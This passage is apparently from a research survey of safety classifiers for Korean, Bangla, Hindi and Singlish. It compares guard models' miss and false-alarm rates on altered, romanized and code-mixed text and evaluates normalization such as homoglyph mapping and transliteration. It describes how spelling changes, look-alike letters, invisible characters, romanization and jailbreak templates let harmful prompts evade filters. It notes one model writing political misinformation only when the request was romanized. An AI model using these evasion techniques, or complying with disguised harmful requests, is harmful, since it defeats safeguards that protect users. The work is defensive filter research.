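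Kakao also chose to launch the third model with few false alarms, even though that meant more misses. That is a reasonable choice for a filter that screens every message, especially since another model checks the replies. But it makes the filter more likely to miss a harmful prompt if altered spelling lowers the prompt's score.

Samsung SDS trained two small models, one to detect harmful content and one to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. *SGuard-v1* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.900 for the content model on Samsung's own Korean data, compared with 0.896 for Kanana Safeguard. On Korean jailbreak tests, the jailbreak model had an average miss rate of 19 percent and a false-alarm rate of 8 percent.

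Samsung's attack tests are a good reason not to infer robustness from an ordinary F1 score. In the hardest Korean test, which used modified jailbreak templates and distracting content, 99.6 percent of attacks got past the content model. Adding the jailbreak model reduced that to 0.5 percent. These attacks changed the wording and context of requests, and the paper gives no separate result for changes in spelling or script. Lee and colleagues at Samsung warn that accuracy may fall under new attack techniques.

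**SafetyGuard.** The telecoms company KT made its Korean guard model by combining the weights of existing models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Vector*, a separate team from the one behind KOTOX, used this rule for most of the weights:

Korean guard = Korean model + (Llama Guard 3 − Llama 3.1)

The difference in brackets represents what Llama 3.1 learned when its developers turned it into a guard model. Adding it to a version of Llama further trained on Korean raised F1 on a public Korean test from 83.3 to 94.8, without new training or Korean harm labels. More training on Korean examples raised F1 to 97.8. The first gain suggests that general training on Korean can help a safety classifier even when the examples labelled for harm are mostly in English.

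KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) comes closest to addressing altered text. It says the training data included slang, euphemisms and "altered spellings", but it gives no separate score for them. The published tests, on 7,342 of KT's own items and 29,146 public ones, measure how well the model classifies chatbot replies, but disguised text is more likely to appear in users' prompts. KT has a separate filter for malicious prompts, but the report gives no test results for it.

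The model card for MarkrAI's *ksafeguard-8b* (2026) focuses on false alarms. Its example is 마약김밥, literally "drug gimbap", a popular name for a rice roll that is hard to stop eating. On a test of harmless Korean prompts, the model had a false-alarm rate of 12.4 percent, against 31.4 percent for the next-best model. It also had an F1 of 0.954 on prompts from a translated English safety test. These results concern the meaning of Korean phrases and don't include a separate test of altered spelling.

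| Guard model | Published Korean tests | Split syllables | Loose jamo | Romanized Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | Internal data | No result | No result | No result |
| SGuard-v1 | Harmful content, jailbreaks, attack tests | No result | No result | No result |
| SafetyGuard | Harmful and harmless replies | No result | No result | No result |
| K-SafeGuard | Translated safety tests, false alarms on idioms | No result | No result | No result |

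Some of the models with "No result" may well cope with split syllables, and their developers may have tested this privately. But a company choosing a guard model can't find out from these published figures.

Scores on standard text aren't a safe basis for estimating the answer either. Kanana Safeguard's F1 on Korean ranges from 0.74 to 0.93 across other developers' tests. SGuard-v1, SafetyGuard and K-SafeGuard each come first in their own developer's Korean comparison. The labels in such tests may also be less reliable in Korean than in English. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared a guard model's verdicts with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.87 in English but 0.60 in Korean, although the comparison used only 120 answers across four languages.

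All four guard models and KOTOX are publicly available. In a few days, an independent team could run the models on the 2,294 original pairs and their altered versions and compare miss rates and false-alarm rates. The team would need to add split syllables, fully romanized sentences, and harmful requests that contain no insults. It should also include ordinary messages with ㅋㅋㅋ and ㄱㅅ to measure false alarms on loose jamo.

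## How well do classifiers handle romanized and code-mixed messages?

KOTOX simulates attempts to get past a filter, but most people who type Hindi or Bangla in Latin letters aren't trying to evade one, so a classifier that fails on their text is failing on ordinary messages. Tests on Bangla show that this failure is common and that training can remove most of it. Mixing languages seems to harm performance less than changing the script, but the evidence on mixing is weaker.

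### How common romanized typing is

Khullar and colleagues studied WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal-health organization, mostly by mothers, pregnant women and caregivers. In their sample, 83 percent of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters, as were 73 percent of the Telugu, 64 percent of the Punjabi, 45 percent of the Kannada and 39 percent of the Marathi messages.

People also romanize Hindi on social media. In a labelled sample of YouTube comments in *Hope Speech Detection* (2019), 52.5 percent were romanized Hindi, 46.5 percent were English and only 1 percent were Hindi in Devanagari. Karamali, in *The Developing Orthographic Conventions of Roman Hindi-Urdu*, cites a 2014 finding that 84 percent of Hindi Facebook posts used Latin letters. None of these samples represents all Indian users, but they come from quite different services, and romanized Hindi is far more common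 than Devanagari in all of them. There is less evidence for Bangla. *BanTH* (2024), a dataset of 37,350 romanized samples labelled for hate speech, describes romanized Bangla as dominant online and attributes this to people being familiar with English keyboards.

Keyboards only partly explain why people romanize their messages. Google's keyboard team reported in *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019) that many Indian users strongly prefer Latin letters for Hindi even with a fully working Devanagari keyboard. In *How, When, and Why Hindi-Urdu Speakers Use the Roman Script* (2026), a doctoral study, most participants wrote this way and generally said it was easier or more socially acceptable, although many disliked it. Safety teams should therefore expect people to keep writing romanized text.

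Romanized text can also cause errors before any classifier reads it, because some moderation systems first detect a message's language and then choose a classifier for that language. In *Hope Speech Detection*, the widely used free tool fastText recognized only 1 percent of the romanized Hindi comments, while Google's tool recognized 94 percent. Romanized Hindi and Urdu are especially hard to tell apart. In their usual scripts, a single character can be enough to distinguish them, but *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) points out that in Latin letters they share the same characters and many of the same letter sequences.

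### Many spellings for one word

South Asian languages have no romanization system that everyone uses, unlike Chinese, which has pinyin. People write roughly what they hear, and the result varies with dialect, convention and personal habit (Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2020, *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*). Commenters on a single blog post spelled भ्रष्टाचार ("corruption") as *bhrastachar*, *bhrashtachar*, *barashtachaar* and *bharastachar*. Even a single Devanagari sign can have two usual spellings, as when सं becomes *sam* in *sampurn* ("complete") and *san* in *sanskrit*.

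The same researchers asked native speakers to romanize thousands of words and to suggest alternatives. They collected an average of 1.8 spellings per word for Hindi, 3.8 for Bengali and 4.2 for Gujarati and Urdu. Some annotators offered more alternatives than others, so these figures don't prove that Bengali spelling is twice as variable as Hindi spelling.

Spelling in romanized Hindi-Urdu varies in regular ways. For a doctoral study, Karamali collected 8,909 Hindi-Urdu posts from X in May 2023 and counted how writers spelled each sound in the most frequent words. They almost always wrote the short *i* as "i". They wrote the long *i* as "i" in 85 percent of cases and "ee" in 13 percent, and the *v* sound as "w" in 80 percent. Karamali calls the links between letters and sounds "remarkably consistent". A classifier could learn such regular patterns from examples, without a list of every possible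 spelling.

Even regular spelling can lose information. Since most writers use "i" for both the short and the long vowel, *din* can be दिन ("day") or दीन ("poor"). A reader or model has to infer the word from context.

### One prompt in three forms

*BanglaShield*, a Bangla dataset from October 2026, offers the best test of what romanization does to safety classification. Its researchers gathered 10,245 prompts from six public sources and gave each one of four severity labels:

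- **Safe:** the prompt contains no harmful request.
- **Offensive:** it is insulting or discriminatory but doesn't ask for harmful help.
- **Harmful:** it asks for help that carries a low or medium risk.
- **Severe:** it asks for help that could have very serious consequences.

Fixed rules converted each source's own categories into these labels, so nobody reread the individual prompts. The researchers then produced every prompt in three forms with the same label. One harmless prompt ends with a question that means "How should I ask for help?":

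| Form | End of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Bangla script | কীভাবে সহায়তা চাইব? |
| Romanized | kibhabe sohayota chaibo? |
| Code-mixed | কীভাবে for চাইব? |

A language model romanized the prompts, keeping the words and their order. For the code-mixed form, a program replaced about 40 percent of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones, each in its usual script. In this example it replaced the Bangla word for "help" with "for", which no bilingual speaker would do. Also, people who mix Bangla and English often write both in Latin letters. The romanized prompts therefore resemble real messages much more closely than the code-mixed ones do.

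Six language models assigned one of the four labels to each of 2,049 test prompts in each form. Three guard models classified the same prompts only as safe or unsafe. In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four labels, with each label counted equally. An unsafe prompt counts as missed only if the model labelled it safe. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Macro-F1, Bangla script | Macro-F1, romanized | Miss rate, Bangla script | Miss rate, code-mixed | Miss rate, romanized |
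|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9 | 41.6 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.5 | 31.7 | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| Command A+ | 37.0 | 17.1 | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.4 | 32.7 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.9 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| TigerLLM | 33.0 | 26.6 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 |
| **Average of the six** | 38.4 | 30.7 | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
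| Llama Guard 3 | – | – | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | – | – | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | – | – | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |

Romanization lowered the six models' macro-F1 by 7.8 points on average and raised their miss rate from 47.0 to 63.4 percent. Code-mixing lowered macro-F1 by only 2.4 points. Results varied widely between models. Gemma 4's performance barely changed, while Command A+ missed almost nine in ten unsafe prompts when they were romanized. TigerLLM's performance also dropped, despite its specialization in Bangla. The test left out the strongest models available at the time, which might do better.

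PolyGuard and IndicGuard, both multilingual classifiers, missed about twice as many unsafe prompts when the prompts were romanized. Llama Guard 3 seemed to improve on romanized prompts because it flagged more of them overall, including many harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate rose from 1.0 to 19.8 percent.

The researchers also had the six models answer the unsafe prompts. The share of appropriate answers fell from 78.3 percent for Bangla script to 68.0 percent for romanized Bangla. Yet the models helped with harmful and severe requests about as often when they were romanized (34.0 percent) as when they were in Bangla script (35.8 percent). Command A+ and TigerLLM helped much less often with romanized requests, apparently because they misunderstood them. GPT-4.1 mini helped more often (53.0 percent, up from 44.2). In one case it refused to write misinformation about a political candidate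 when the request was in Bangla script, but wrote it when the request was romanized.

GPT-4.1 mini could also act on requests that a filter missed. With IndicGuard as an input filter, it helped with 17.4 percent of harmful and severe requests in Bangla script and 33.8 percent in romanized form. Command A+, behind the same filter, helped with 16.8 percent in Bangla script and 10.6 percent in romanized form. These figures are rough because language models judged the answers, and the two main judges agreed only 48 percent of the time on whether an answer helped.

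### What training on romanized prompts achieved

*BanglaShield* then trained its own classifier, starting from MuRIL, a small model already trained on Indian-language text, including pairs of native and romanized versions. The new training set contained 7,172 of the prompts, each in all three forms, or 21,516 texts in total.

| Result on the test prompts | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
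|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| Miss rate | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The classifier labelled 81.7 percent of the prompts correctly in all three forms, compared with 34.5 to 45.9 percent for the six language models. The classifier has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Gemma 4.

However, the test probably overstated how well the classifier would work in use. The classifier's training and test prompts came from the same six sources and followed the same labelling rules, whereas the language models had only a one-line description of the labels. The safe prompts were also unusually easy to recognize. Of the 698 in the test set, 576 were product complaints turned into customer-service questions with templates. A filter that flagged everything except product complaints would catch every unsafe prompt and wrongly flag only the other 122 safe ones.

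The classifier made no errors on the product complaints, so all its false alarms must be among those 122. The published scores imply about 17 false alarms in Bangla script and 24 in romanized form, or rates of roughly 14 and 20 percent. Those rates would be too high for a filter that blocks messages, and they are a better guide to how the classifier would treat everyday questions than the overall score is.

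### LionGuard 2 and Singapore's mixed English

Singaporeans often speak and write Singlish, a form of English that includes words from Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for such text that the Singapore government runs on AI Guardian, its platform for AI safety tools. Developers can use the classifier on both users' messages and a chatbot's replies.

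LionGuard 2 first uses an OpenAI model to turn the whole message into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A small network with 0.85 million parameters then uses the embedding to calculate one score for "unsafe" and scores for six categories of harm, most of which have two levels of severity. Only the small network needs training, which takes less than two minutes. However, the government doesn't control the OpenAI model and may have to retrain the network if OpenAI changes it.

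The training set has 26,207 texts: 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums, 2,098 comments that a language model had rewritten as chatbot questions, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. Three language models labelled them, chosen from six because their labels agreed best with those of six human annotators. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil made the results worse, so the researchers left it out. The only words from other languages in the final set are those in naturally mixed comments.

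The table gives F1 in percent on RabakBench, a Singaporean safety test.

| Classifier | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | Not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.2 | 47.3 |

LionGuard 2 scored 87.8 on one of the Chinese and Malay versions and 78.4 on the other, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. Either way, it came first in both. The comparison somewhat favors LionGuard 2 because RabakBench uses the same harm categories as LionGuard 2's training data and the two projects share an author.

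LionGuard 2 also handled typos well. When the researchers randomly changed capitals, punctuation and spelling in the Singlish messages, its F1 fell from 87.1 to 85.6, while OpenAI Moderation's fell from 64.0 to 52.2.

Two further experiments help explain the scores. Training only on Singaporean comments gave an average F1 of 80.3, training only on public English data gave 45.3, and combining them gave 81.5. The comments also differ from the English data in topic and local references, so mixed language doesn't explain all of the gain. In a separate trial, further training Llama Guard 3 on local data raised its F1 on Singlish from 55.2 to 89.8 with the same tokenizer. As with KOTOX, the classifier mainly needed examples of the kind of writing it had handled poorly.

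Performance depended on the embedding model as well as the training data. With the same data and the same kind of small network, F1 on Singlish was 88.1 with OpenAI's embeddings and between 44.6 and 64.2 with those of five other models. The network can only use information in the embedding, so it can learn little if the embedding model represents Singlish poorly.

### Code-mixing and safety

Most safety research on code-mixing concerns chat models, and it generally finds that mixing weakens their refusals. The survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often comply with mixed requests that they would refuse in English. The problem grows as a prompt combines more languages, especially languages with little training data. The survey attributes this to mixed prompts containing fewer of the familiar words that safeguards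 rely on. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) found that words signalling harm tended to have less influence on a model's answer in code-mixed prompts than in English ones.

*BanglaShield* reports smaller effects. Replacing words in Bangla prompts lowered the six models' macro-F1 by 2.6 points when the new words were English, 2.2 when they were Hindi and 1.8 when they were Urdu. Replacing a larger share of the words made little difference. But these prompts started out in Bangla, so an English replacement may have been easier for a model than the original word. Tests that start from English replace words in the language the model usually knows best. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and developers can't assume from the Bangla results that mixing is harmless.

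Standard toxicity tools also have trouble with mixed text, since an English tool may recognize only the English part of a sentence. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) proposes ToxGate, a system that learns when to rely on an English toxicity score, an Indian-language abuse score and a set of severity rules. In some of the paper's tests, classifiers were trained on one dataset and tested on another. Among the tenth of messages that these classifiers rated most likely to be abusive, 84.6 percent were abusive without ToxGate and 88.3 percent with it. This modest gain could save moderators from reviewing some messages that aren't abusive.

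### Separating script from language and vocabulary

A classifier that misses a romanized, code-mixed message may have weak knowledge of the language, little experience of the language in that script, or difficulty with mixed vocabulary. Four ways of writing "have to go to the office tomorrow" in Hindi show how to tell these causes apart:

| | Devanagari | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi word for "office" | कल दफ़्तर जाना है | kal daftar jaana hai |
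| English word for "office" | कल ऑफ़िस जाना है | kal office jaana hai |

Moving across a row changes only the script, and moving down a column changes only the vocabulary. Going from the English sentence to "kal office jaana hai" changes the language and the vocabulary and introduces Hindi words in an unfamiliar script, so any of these changes could explain a drop in accuracy.

Many studies make this last kind of comparison. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on seven tasks in English and in romanized mixtures of English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.7 percent in English and 61.2 percent in the most heavily mixed version, while the small model Mistral-3B lost 17.5 points. These figures show how much worse a bilingual user's results might be, but not which cause is responsible.

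The researchers also varied the amount of mixing while keeping everything in Latin letters. Accuracy generally fell as mixing increased, which suggests that vocabulary or knowledge of the language plays a part. But this experiment gives little information about toxicity detection, one of the tasks with the lowest accuracy, because all three versions of that task were heavily mixed. The versions labeled light, medium and heavy had average mixing scores of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

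Researchers can test a model's knowledge of a language by comparing languages written in the same script. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 142 answers in each of three romanized languages. Qwen3.5-35B wrongly answered in English 2.8 percent of the time for Hindi and 16.2 percent for Kannada. Both languages were in the Latin alphabet, so the difference more likely comes from weaker knowledge of romanized Kannada than from the script. Although the study tested writing and a classifier only has to read, a guard model built on Qwen could well have the same weakness.

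*BanglaShield* best isolates the effect of script because it compares Bangla script with romanized Bangla while keeping the words, order and label the same. Khullar and colleagues made a similar comparison with medical questions and found an average drop of 5.4 points. In both studies a language model wrote the romanized versions, which may be tidier than what people type. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) generated 150,000 extra Hindi samples with dropped vowels and casual spellings because its rule-based romanization was too regular.

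The *BanglaShield* researchers went a step further and trained three more versions of their classifier, each on one form only. The table shows macro-F1.

| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 |

The version trained on Bangla script lost 48 points when the same prompts appeared in Latin letters. Training on romanized prompts recovered 41 of those points, with the same base model, tokenizer and number of examples. The remaining 7 could come from distinctions that romanization erases or from MuRIL's weaker representations of romanized Bangla.

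Conversely, the version trained on romanized prompts did badly on Bangla script, so a classifier can fail on a language's standard script if all its labelled examples are in another. MuRIL had already learned from romanized text before this training, but that was evidently not enough for safety judgements learned in one script to transfer to the other.

Longer token sequences can't explain the losses either. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared the same South Asian sentences in native script and Latin letters. Qwen2.5's tokenizer used 0.28 to 0.75 times as many tokens for the romanized version. PolyGuard-Qwen is based on Qwen2.5, so it probably received fewer tokens for romanized Bangla than for Bangla script. It still missed almost twice as many unsafe prompts in romanized Bangla.

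## Can text be restored to standard form before it is classified?

Training on romanized prompts recovered most of the performance the Bangla classifier had lost, but many companies use a guard model or moderation service that they can't retrain. They can still convert altered text to standard form before classifying it. This works almost perfectly for differences in encoding. Conversions that require more guesswork produce more errors, some of which affect people who were writing normally.

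The table lists the main repairs, from the least guesswork to the most.

| Repair | Restores | Destroys | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical normalization (NFC) | One encoding for é or 한 | Nothing a reader can see | Changes of spelling, letter or script |
| Compatibility normalization (NFKC) | Full-width, circled and other styled letters | Superscripts and fractions | Look-alikes from other scripts |
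| Removing invisible characters | Words with a hidden character inside | Some Persian and Sinhala spellings, joined emojis | Any visible change |
| Mapping homoglyphs | Latin words that contain a few foreign letters | Real Russian or Greek words, if the mapping covers all text | Misspelling, romanization |
| Converting romanized text | The native script | Names, slang and English words that the software misreads | Words that only context can settle, if the software works word by word |
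| Rewriting by a language model | Potentially anything the model can read | The writer's own wording | Words the model doesn't recognize |

### Encodings and styled letters

Canonical normalization merges encodings that should look the same on screen, so it removes little information that a classifier could use. It also leaves most English text unchanged, because no normalization form alters unaccented Latin letters, ordinary digits or basic punctuation.

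Consistent normalization has a small benefit. It raised the score of Gorman and Pinter's Hindi parser from 87.09 to 87.38, eliminating about 2 percent of its errors.

Developers can still normalize text incorrectly when it arrives in pieces, as a chatbot's answer often does. The Unicode Consortium notes that joining two normalized strings can produce a string that isn't normalized. Suppose one piece ends in 가 and the next begins with a conjoining final ㄱ. Each piece is in NFC, but in NFC the joined text would contain the single block 각. An output filter should therefore join the pieces before normalizing them.

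Compatibility normalization (NFKC) changes more characters than canonical normalization does. It is why XGLM's tokenizer lost so little accuracy on styled letters, although NFKC fails to rebuild most Korean syllables from loose jamo. The Unicode Consortium compares it to converting text to lowercase, which helps identify the core meaning but isn't always appropriate. For example, NFKC turns "2¼ cups" in a recipe into "21⁄4 cups". Safety judgements seldom depend on fractions, so NFKC is usually a reasonable choice for the copy that a classifier reads.

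### Accents and invisible characters

Some developers go beyond normalization and delete accents, usually by splitting each character into a letter and its marks and then removing the marks. This is harmful in many languages because the marks carry meaning. In Hindi, it would turn कुल (*kul*, "total") into कल (*kal*, "yesterday" or "tomorrow"), since Unicode classifies the vowel sign for *u* as a combining mark. The method is also inconsistent in Latin script. It removes the accent from é but leaves the Polish ł and the Danish ø unchanged because Unicode doesn't treat them as a letter plus a mark.

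Gorman and Pinter describe a Greek language model, GreekBERT, whose developers stripped all accents from its training text. It analyses word forms poorly, perhaps for that reason. Yet they cite a medical model that defined Romanian terms better when the terms were written without accents, which Romanians often leave out in everyday writing. A model seems to do best on the form common in its training data, so deleting accents helps only if that data mostly lacked them. Adding accents back afterwards is unreliable. In one study of Vietnamese, software that tried to restore them got more than 40 percent of words wrong.

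Invisible characters look like a safer target. A zero-width space inside a word changes the tokens but not what a person sees, and deleting it restores the word exactly. However, some invisible characters belong to correct spelling. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives several examples:

- A string of Persian letters that means "names of" means "a letter" when it contains a zero-width non-joiner, which stops two letters from connecting.
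- The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without the same character.
- In the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka, removing a zero-width joiner breaks up the letter group for "Sri".

Emojis use joiners too. As Di Cristofaro shows, the emoji of a woman juggling combines a juggling person, a skin tone, a joiner, a female sign and a character that specifies the picture form. Without the joiner, a phone may display a juggler followed by a separate female sign.

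Some training pipelines have probably deleted these characters already. The vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual model, contains neither the joiner nor the non-joiner, and Gorman and Pinter suspect that "an overzealous preprocessing routine" removed them. The Unicode Consortium recommends a more careful rule for names and other identifiers, which allows a joiner only where the neighbouring letters give it a purpose. A safety filter could likewise delete a non-joiner between two Latin letters and keep one between two Persian letters.

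### Look-alike letters

Normalization doesn't merge Latin a with Cyrillic а, so homoglyphs need a separate table. Unicode publishes one, the confusables data, which links each character to a *prototype*, a standard character or sequence that it resembles. For text written from left to right, a program uses the table as follows:

1. Decompose the text with NFD.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
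3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, so that Cyrillic с becomes Latin c.
4. Apply NFD again.

The result is the text's *skeleton*. Two strings count as confusable if they have the same skeleton, so a word-list filter can catch a disguised word by comparing the skeleton of each word in the message with those of the listed words.

A skeleton is a poor input for a language model, though. The table maps capital I to lowercase L, so "Illness" becomes "lllness". The Unicode Consortium says skeletons are "not intended for display" and likens them to hash codes, which are useful only for comparison. A developer who wants readable text for a guard model has to select only the mappings that restore words.

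The order of the steps also matters. The confusables table and NFKC replace 31 characters differently, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, the old long s (ſ) is a form of s but looks like f, so NFKC turns "teſt" into "test", while the table turns it into "teft". Running NFKC first avoids the conflict and leaves only about 600 of the table's roughly 6,500 entries relevant to finding Latin look-alikes.

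Applying even those mappings to every message would corrupt text in other languages. The Russian word сор ("litter") would become the English word "cop", because all its letters have Latin look-alikes. A better rule is to replace letters only in words that mix scripts, such as an English "doctor" with one Cyrillic о. Unicode's test for mixed scripts already allows for normal combinations, such as the three scripts of Japanese. The replacement rule would miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, but flagging every string made up entirely of look-alikes would be worse, because the Unicode Consortium warns that this would flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

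Look-alike characters are also common in ordinary writing. Di Cristofaro notes that they are widespread on social media, where people and brands use the look of letters to build an identity, so a filter should judge the restored words and not the look-alikes themselves.

### Training text and incoming text

A developer can apply these repairs to the training data, to incoming text, or to both. The best evidence on this choice comes from detectors of AI-written text, which people also try to evade by altering characters. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 1.55 million English texts and tested them on RAID, a public benchmark that includes eleven kinds of alteration. They repaired text by replacing homoglyphs, tidying punctuation, and removing accents, invisible characters and extra spaces.

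The table gives the share of AI-written texts that the main detector caught when its threshold wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written ones.

| Training text | Text at the moment of use | AI-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% |

Normalizing the training text removed useful examples. RAID contains the same articles in several altered versions. Normalization turned the versions with homoglyphs, zero-width spaces or extra white space back into exact copies of the originals, and the researchers then deleted these duplicates. This cut a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4 percent, and left no examples of those three alterations in the training data.

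Normalizing the training text did no obvious damage as long as incoming text was normalized too. Otherwise, the detector caught only 11 percent of AI-written texts with homoglyphs and 1 percent of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 86 and 74 percent, and normalizing the incoming text as well raised both to 97 percent. For other alterations, such as misspelling and paraphrasing, normalization made very little difference.

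The evidence for normalizing incoming text is strong, but the evidence for training on raw text is weaker than the table suggests. When incoming text was normalized, training on raw text improved the result by only 2.1 points. Training one detector with three different random seeds gave results up to 10.7 points apart, so a 2.1-point gain could easily be chance. Training on raw text is still a sensible backup, because no homoglyph table is complete and the classifier will sometimes receive characters that normalization has missed.

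Normalizing training data can also be harmless, as it was for the Hindi parser. Its normalization merged different encodings of the same word, and incoming text went through the same complete and exact procedure, so the parser did not need to learn the other encodings. A developer can therefore safely apply NFC to both training and incoming text, but should keep altered examples in the training data when normalization depends on a homoglyph table or guesswork.

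Mady and colleagues tested only English and left open whether their method works for other scripts. As it stands, it would damage text in many of them because it deletes all combining marks and joiners, including the Hindi vowel sign in कुल and the zero-width non-joiner in Persian.

### From Latin letters to the native script

The spelling of romanized Hindi varies, so a character table can't turn "main ghar ja raha hoon" back into मैं घर जा रहा हूँ. Software has to learn the conversion from examples, and it often gets words wrong.

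*Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (2026) reports that IndicXlit, a widely used converter, picks the right native spelling for 60.5 percent of words on a standard South Asian test, or 72.1 percent when a further step re-ranks its candidates. IndicXlit converts words one at a time, while converters that read whole sentences can use context. One such model, with 60 million parameters, got 13 percent of Hindi words and 25 percent of Bengali words wrong in *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali*. However, a program had romanized most of that paper's dataset, so the model would probably make more errors on real messages.

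At a 13 percent error rate, a ten-word Hindi message has about a one-in-four chance of coming out entirely correct (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25), assuming that errors are independent. The errors matter less than this suggests, because a classifier may need only one or two telling words and many errors are minor. *LipiMix* (2026), which converts mixed Nepali and English to Devanagari, reports that 21.85 percent of words were wrong. Yet ten native speakers rated the accuracy of its conversions of 500 social media sentences at an average of 4.61 out of 5. Regularizing the spelling before conversion reduced the share of wrong characters from 7.24 to 5.96 percent.

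Other errors change the meaning. The model in *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* turned "kya hal hai" ("how's it going?") into क्या हल हैं, roughly "what are the solutions?", because *hal* can stand for हाल ("condition") or हल ("solution"). It also changed wording it should have kept, replacing the Hindi for "you came" with "you have arrived". Errors were most common in messages of fewer than five words, which offer little context, and chat messages and insults are often that short.

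The *BanglaShield* results show that a perfect converter would roughly halve the share of unsafe romanized prompts that IndicGuard and PolyGuard miss. Llama Guard 3 would miss slightly more of these prompts than it does now, but its false alarms would almost disappear.

Conversion helps a classifier much less if it has already been trained on romanized text. For the *BanglaShield* classifier trained on all three forms, perfect conversion would raise macro-F1 on romanized prompts by only 3.4 points, and the errors of a converter that gets a quarter of the words wrong might well outweigh that gain. A developer who can retrain the classifier on romanized text should do so first and treat conversion as a fallback.

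Native script isn't always the best form to convert text into. In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), language models judged Roman Urdu more consistently than Urdu in its native script. The paper calls this result suggestive because it comes from two datasets, one in Roman Urdu and one in mixed Urdu and English, and the second is labeled for emotion instead of harm. The result is still a good reason to measure a classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate on both scripts before choosing which one to convert to.

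### Rewriting by a language model

A large language model can use context and general knowledge to restore a message. Khullar and colleagues tested this on messages to the Indian maternal-health service, using GPT-4o to rewrite romanized messages in the native script or translate them into English. GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B then classified each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The scores are F1 percentages, weighted by how common each label is.

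| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Native script, unchanged | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized, unchanged | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized, rewritten in native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Romanized, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Native script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |

Rewriting romanized messages in the native script closed almost the whole gap between them and native-script messages for Qwen3-80B. GPT-4o did better on the rewritten messages than on those originally written in native script, which is possible because the two groups contain different messages. Translation into English helped less with romanized messages and worsened results for native-script ones, probably because it changes the words as well as the script.

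This is the best evidence for restoration on real romanized messages, but sorting medical questions is a different task from detecting harm. The improvement in F1 also doesn't show whether rewriting reduced false alarms on romanized messages. Before rewriting, four leading models wrongly labelled 7.4 percent of the harmless romanized messages as emergencies, compared with 3.8 percent of those in native script.

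A rewriting model can also change a message in ways that matter more for safety than for medicine. It might soften an insult, refuse to copy a harmful request, or follow an instruction in the message instead of transcribing it. It can also produce fluent text with the wrong meaning, as the fine-tuned Qwen model did with disguised Korean. Such text looks normal, so it gives the classifier no sign of the error.

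One safeguard is to check each rewritten message against the original. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes such a check for romanized training data. A language model converted native text to Latin letters, each result was compared with its source for meaning and script, and faulty ones were rewritten. Translating from English first and then changing the script produced fewer invented details than doing both at once. In a safety filter, such checks would add at least one model call per message, so they make most sense for the small share of messages that a faster classifier can't label with confidence.

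### Romanizing everything

The opposite approach is to convert every language to Latin letters and train the model only on that form. This avoids the hardest guess, since fixed rules are enough to convert many native scripts to Latin letters. *SN-WER* (2026), a study of speech recognition in Indian languages, found that such rules made fewer than 0.1 percent of distinct words identical to another word.

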